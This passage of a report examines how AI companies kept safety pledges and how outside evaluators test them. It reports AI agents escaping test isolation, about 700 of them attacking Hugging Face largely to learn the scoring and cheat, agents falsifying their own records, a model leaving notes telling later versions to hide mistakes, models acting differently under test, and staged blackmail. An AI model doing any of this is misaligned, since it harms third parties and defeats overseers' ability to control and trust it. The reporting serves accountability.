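That makes 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Some of the lost points were close calls. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point for helping citizens because the fund covered AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact.

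The scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting counts for more than three times as much as rewards for outsiders, because it has seven indicators and rewards have two. If every commitment counted equally, OpenAI would score 85% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The paper's average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that gets all three points by default in the detailed tables because it doesn't train frontier models. The average is 22.9% with those points and 16.7% if Palantir scores zero. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned a point for anything they had done, and none of them earned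 all three.

Default points also inflate the highest score, 92% for marking AI-made audio and images, because half the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. Seven of Palantir's 14 points were default points for things it had no reason to do.

A zero is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have done nothing or may not have published what it did. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, since it had not published enough about which risks they covered. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting, so a company could fulfil the other seven without publishing anything about them. Companies also have a reason to keep their protection of model weights secret, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company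 met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is possible.

The method can also overrate companies, since it uses only their own documents as evidence. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Several companies have published their own accounts of how they kept the promises. Meta says it met the information-sharing commitment by publicly releasing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cites a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but does not say that the scheme covers its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it took, which gives critics specific claims to check.

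### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, but these averages alone don't show whether it raised its members' scores.

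Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Members earned two of the 30 points almost automatically, because Wang and colleagues accepted Forum membership as proof that a company shares information with rivals and belongs to a body that discusses risks. Without those two indicators, members would average 73% and the others 42%. The gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it has another cause.

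Early signing may explain the Forum members' higher scores, since all six signed in July 2023. The seven companies that signed that month averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. But Inflection, the only early signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. It is a weak test because Microsoft hired away most of its staff in March 2024. With no other early signer outside the Forum, the data can't further separate the effect of early signing from that of membership.

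Company size alone explains little of the difference in scores. Apple and Nvidia were among the world's three most valuable companies at the end of 2024, but Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic, both far smaller, came first and second.

The type of company seems to matter more. The White House wrote the July 2023 text for models stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, all of which belonged to companies that are now Forum members. Such companies were already writing long technical reports on each new model, which earned them points. Cohere and Stability AI also train their own models, but with much less money, and scored 43% and 37%. The best explanation is that companies scored well if they trained leading models and could also afford to test and document them. The Forum recruits that kind of company, so membership is probably more a sign of a high score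 than a cause of it.

A better test would compare each company's scores from before and after it joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, nearly a year after the four founders, and both scored 67%, while the founders averaged 78%. The gap could mean that the Forum gradually improves its members or that the founders were more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

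OpenAI's score of 83% shows that it was doing most of what it had promised by the end of 2024, but it doesn't show how much the company would have done without promising. For example, OpenAI earned a point for a reward scheme that it launched in April 2023, three months before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what changed.

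### The Seoul commitments, and how many companies kept them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are easier to check because they required a document by a set date. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), required the framework to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds.

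01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA later joined the original 16 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven, with xAI's still marked as a draft. METR listed twelve by March 2025, including NVIDIA's, and the same twelve in December 2025. The best count is therefore 12 of 20 companies, or 10 of the original 16.

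The eight that had not published were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). IBM and Samsung might count under a looser standard. METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither is a framework for severe risks. As of June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework.

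The publication dates suggest that the promise had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025. The number jumped around the deadline and then stopped growing, as one would expect if several companies were writing frameworks because they had promised to. This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the White House audit. It doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, which had published theirs in 2023. The effect may also be small, since some late publishers might soon have needed a framework under laws in Europe and California anyway.

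Counting documents also gives credit for weak ones. The promise had specific contents, and METR recorded in December 2025 which frameworks contained them:

| Test | Signatories that pass, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Framework sets capability thresholds | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Framework has conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Framework has all three | 6 |

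The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon and xAI have no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text covers development as well as deployment. METR checked only whether each element was present, so even the six may not have kept the whole promise. Four of them have since been criticised for weakening their pledges to pause.

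By METR's records, between six and twelve companies kept the Seoul commitments, depending on whether one counts every company that published the document or only those whose document contained what it was supposed to. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, published its own tracker after the deadline and concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The watchdog also credited many policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with dealing specifically with serious risks such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

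In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they broke a promise.

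SaferAI's scores are much lower than those in the White House audit because its test is harder. Wang and colleagues gave a point for reaching a minimum, while SaferAI compared young companies with industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI also took its criteria from an earlier paper by its own staff, so another team might have chosen different ones. Its most persuasive result is that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and this result depends little on the comparison with other industries.

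Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks as written, and a company could do more or less than its framework promises. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions with no published list of changes to explain why, so outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to notice the weakening.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

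Earlier scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
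| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Most companies' scores rose in the second half of 2025, but then every company's score except Meta's fell. The top companies' scores fell only slightly. OpenAI's fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI fell furthest, from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. They also found large gaps in xAI's testing for dangerous abilities.

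The weakest area was existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's summary lists the highest grade in this area as C-, but the highest in its table is D+. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and graded them above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. The two D+ grades are still slightly better than the D that Anthropic and OpenAI received in December.

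Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its framework was still the most detailed of the nine, so it could earn a better grade for detail while losing a firm commitment. Because a single grade can't show both, the reviewers' comments are a better guide than the grade to whether companies are keeping their word.

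Some score changes may reflect changes in the audit rather than in the companies. The July 2026 edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use of AI, and Robert Trager, a co-author of the race model that includes luck, joined the panel. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, although the company has never published a safety framework. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that swing came from the reviewers. They also cannot recalculate the results, as they can with Wang and colleagues' 480 scores.

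The institute campaigns for AI regulation as well as auditing companies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign, which it advertises beside *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its announcement of the previous Index. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an Axios article, points out that several panel members share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helps to write AI bills. The institute says it picked panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

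Two indicators give companies credit for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither seems to have had much effect on grades. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but the company still got a D for information sharing, the area that contains both indicators.

The panel's opinions probably matter more than those two indicators. Experts who were less worried about losing control of AI would surely have given higher grades for existential safety, but they would be less likely to change the order of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the first three places in the White House audit, with OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic came first in SaferAI's assessment. The three teams used different methods and roughly agree on who is ahead, but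 all of them rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may partly be ranking openness.

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Mistral did not, but it told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it would be dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. The objection is partly fair for indicators such as protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which a company can hardly control once the weights are public. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since NVIDIA also releases open models and has published one.

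The institute wants the Index to put "reputational pressure" on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside them. He pointed to the number of companies taking part, but that was five, the same number as in December 2025, when the Index covered eight companies. Meta is the most likely example of an effect, since it published a fuller framework and moved up two places. But Meta was also preparing for legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, and the Index doesn't show whether it improved because of a bad grade or because of the coming laws.

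## What outside evaluators have found inside AI companies

The audits of company promises depend on what companies choose to publish. Outside evaluators can also test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. But they need the company's permission, and the company usually keeps some control over what the evaluators publish.

### How an evaluation works

An outside evaluation usually has six steps:

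1. The evaluator and the company agree on access: which models and documents the evaluator may use, how it will protect them, and what it may publish.
2. They agree on a scope, which can be a whole company or one chapter of one report.
3. The evaluator gathers evidence by giving models tasks, reading records or interviewing staff.
4. The evaluator writes a draft for the company, which can include confidential details.
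5. The company checks the draft for mistakes and secrets, and may ask for changes or redactions.
6. The evaluator publishes the result.

Outsiders find the company's review of an evaluator's report the hardest step to judge. Before OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss, METR (2025) reviewed how the company was testing it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI later asked METR to remove a comparison with an unpublished draft from its summary, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison and did not change its conclusions. METR also comments on redactions where it can. In a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR (2026) compared the public version with the full one and assessed Anthropic's reasons for the cuts.

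The gpt-oss review also produced a rare count of how many of an evaluator's recommendations a company adopted. OpenAI adopted 8 of METR's 17, including 5 of the 6 that METR considered most urgent. It adopted 5 of the 7 on getting the model to show its full abilities in the tests, but only 2 of the 6 on running additional tests. OpenAI might have made some of these changes without METR's advice.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The blogger miclchen collected dates from the documents that companies and evaluators publish with new models in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5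 for eight days. An evaluator who found a serious problem on the last day would have had to ask the company to postpone a launch it had already prepared.

Tests before release also miss the models that companies use internally and may never sell. METR tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four after each company had approved what METR could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new products. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarised the result: models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small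 "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without permission and pursues its own goals.

### Four testers compared

METR and Apollo Research do much the same work as two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but on different terms.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like at Anthropic; agreed investigations at other companies | Models before release; six staff inside OpenAI | Models before release, some with safeguards removed | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
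| Money | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | Began with philanthropic grants | British taxpayers | US taxpayers |
| Who could put pressure on it | Companies that grant access | Companies that grant access | Ministers, and companies that grant access | The commerce secretary, and companies that grant access |
| Publication | Its own reports, subject to redactions | Its own reports, subject to redactions | Its own research; it reports many flaws privately to developers | Some results; most stay with the government and the developer |

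CAISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and work in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

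CAISI publishes few results from those 40 evaluations, so their effect on the companies is hard to see. Politics also limits its independence. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the US AI Action Plan, which aims to win the AI race. CAISI's tests are also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. A government that wants to win has reason to look for weaknesses an enemy could exploit, but less reason to publish findings that might slow its own companies.

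The government institutes do have a record of getting flaws fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by changing its systems and retraining models. This is the company's own account, but the changes are specific and followed directly from the reports. They also demanded little of OpenAI and improved its products, so they are an easier test than findings that challenge a company's plans or its claims about safety.

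### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who visits for a week depends on the company to point out what is important, while one embedded there can follow up a strange answer the next day. Amodei's September essay proposed embedding evaluators, and Anthropic announced its terms for this on 15 October 2026.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR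 researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started there, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

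Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and be open about redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The publicity may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

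OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR runs two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success).
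- Transluce, a research organisation, looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, helps to find faults while models are training.

All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

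Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

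Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers thought these terms fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but he approves of the four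 assessors and hopes it will lead to the access Altman described.

Anthropic's announcement repeated Amodei's comparison with bank examiners, which works only in part:

| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law | An agreement with the company | An agreement with the company |
| Can the company refuse them? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size | Large teams at the biggest banks | Six people | Six people for four months |
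| Contact with staff | Whoever they need | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with narrow redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Can they require changes? | Yes, through the regulator | No | No |

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said he expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and he regards the arrangement as a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed it as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can tell the public what it finds. Its power depends on that freedom, because it has no regulator behind it to order a change.

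### What METR found at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its tests could no longer settle the question because Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

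METR (2026) concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues might disagree, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use showed no sign that the model could automate research.

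In response to the review, Anthropic prepared changes to the public report, and METR published a second review that took them into account. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025 had also led to revisions. But Anthropic did not have to hold back a model or add a safeguard, since METR agreed that the risk was low. The episode therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its evaluators thought a model was dangerous.

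For METR's next, much more extensive investigation, Anthropic gave the researchers internal data and let them interview staff from mid-August to late October 2026. They studied whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and how much of any increase came from AI itself, relying partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

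Outsiders could not have measured this as accurately, because part of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. The weakest evidence was again a survey, in which users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is hard to reconcile with progress that had only doubled, unless people overestimate the benefit or bottlenecks elsewhere limit its effect.

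METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had revised its February report after METR's criticism, but its next report still gave too mild a picture of the same subject.

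Anthropic also removed a good deal from METR's report. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The concern about helping other companies is plausible, because some of the race models predict that rivals cut corners when they learn how close they are, and instructions for faster progress would do more harm than a number. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR on the question where its access mattered most.

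McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and new steps on safety and security, but did not promise a slowdown. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for slower progress. It may have troubled investors less, since METR had confirmed that the company's technology was improving quickly and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

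### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited METR to examine how the agents had behaved. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI.

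*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the damage to its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except a general account of the scope and terms.

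The three investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After the first visit they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back. When their second report still found gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records and invited them back again. They eventually worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

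The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents took part even though they recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

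These findings have limits. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. But they stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

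During the investigation, OpenAI supplied more data each time the evaluators found a gap. It also drew on their work for its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is less clear whether the investigation made OpenAI's later testing safer, since the company's remedies were out of scope and METR could not judge them. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

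The November agreements are the most visible later change, but they have several possible causes. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued the company the same week, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents. The attack would have embarrassed OpenAI even without an outside report, but METR showed how large it had been and, in a closely watched case, that a developer could admit investigators within weeks. METR had proposed such investigations for serious incidents on 28 July, as The Decoder reported, one day before its staff arrived at OpenAI.

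### How far to trust the findings

Companies can withdraw the access they give outside evaluators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. Their admission shows why an investigation is only partly independent when the company being investigated sets the scope and edits the text.

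METR's record is reasonable evidence against the suspicion that it hides bad news. It called a client's evidence inadequate, published a figure that complicated Anthropic's message on pacing, and reported an attack by 700 agents when the public had heard of one or two. It is harder to rule out omissions that readers never see, such as a question an evaluator decided not to ask. Companies also choose their evaluators, so they could switch to a more accommodating one. A law requiring audits would stop companies from refusing them, but might still let companies choose the auditor.

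Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some control. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several rivals is an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, but believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It restricts which staff can see records from which models (METR, 2026).

METR depends less on the companies it assesses for money than most auditors do, because donations fund it and it does not accept payment from those companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so its survival should not depend on any single developer. But it couldn't do much of its work without free access to the companies' models, and the access it received for one short investigation was worth $400,000, which is a substantial gift. Refusing free access would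 mean spending donors' money on the products of the company under investigation, which would create a different conflict of interest.

Outside evaluators have few staff, which limits what they can notice. Embedding them in companies gives them more time, and METR plans to spend its new funding on risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. Small teams can still be effective on narrow tasks. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to METR (2026). None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage. An exercise this narrow can't show that the rest of the company is secure.

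The most difficult objection to these evaluations is that a model may pass a test for deception because it recognised the test, not because it is honest. Research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had begun leaving notes advising later versions to hide mistakes from users.

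Evaluators have also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into bad behaviour. In 2025 the UK institute criticised many tests for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that developers don't share, because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic study in which models threatened to blackmail a fictional user after the researchers had deliberately closed off most of their other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a fair reason to run such a test, but the result can't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

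At OpenAI, Apollo is trying to get around both problems by relying less on staged tests. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Staged tests are the main evidence only for the second claim. For the first and third, Apollo can look at what happened during training and internal use.

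A model might tamper with the records of what it does. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the agent records they checked after the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR urged companies to protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as their most critical security systems.

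## Company decisions to hold back models or to drop earlier promises

An outside evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but only its developer or a government can keep it off the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Meanwhile, the leading companies loosened their written promises to pause.

These cases are easy to date but hard to interpret. The public hears of a hold only if someone announces or leaks it, so nobody can count the models that companies quietly delayed. METR's October investigation of Anthropic drew on three finished but unreleased models, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was holding them back or preparing to launch them. Announcing a hold can also be good publicity, because customers learn how powerful the next product will be.

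### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that only a consortium of technology companies got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it restricted the model because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Glasswing's members would use it to repair their own code first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling.

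Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of its best public one. According to the software vendor WaveSpeedAI, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on a standard test of software repair, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the hold was short, and Anthropic released a safer version in June, having said from the start that it wanted customers to use models of this class eventually. The members of Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which any AI company would want as customers, so the arrangement suited Anthropic's business as well as its stated purpose.

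Five months later, OpenAI similarly reserved the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. It may have been following Anthropic, but it had also set its own precedent in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

### OpenAI delays one Astra model and shelves the next

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to "halt further development" of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. It slowed the model's development and told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*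 (2026).

This is the clearest case of a published threshold leading to a hold, because OpenAI had defined the level more than a year before Astra approached it. The hold stopped less work than the phrase "halt further development" suggests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough. It launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

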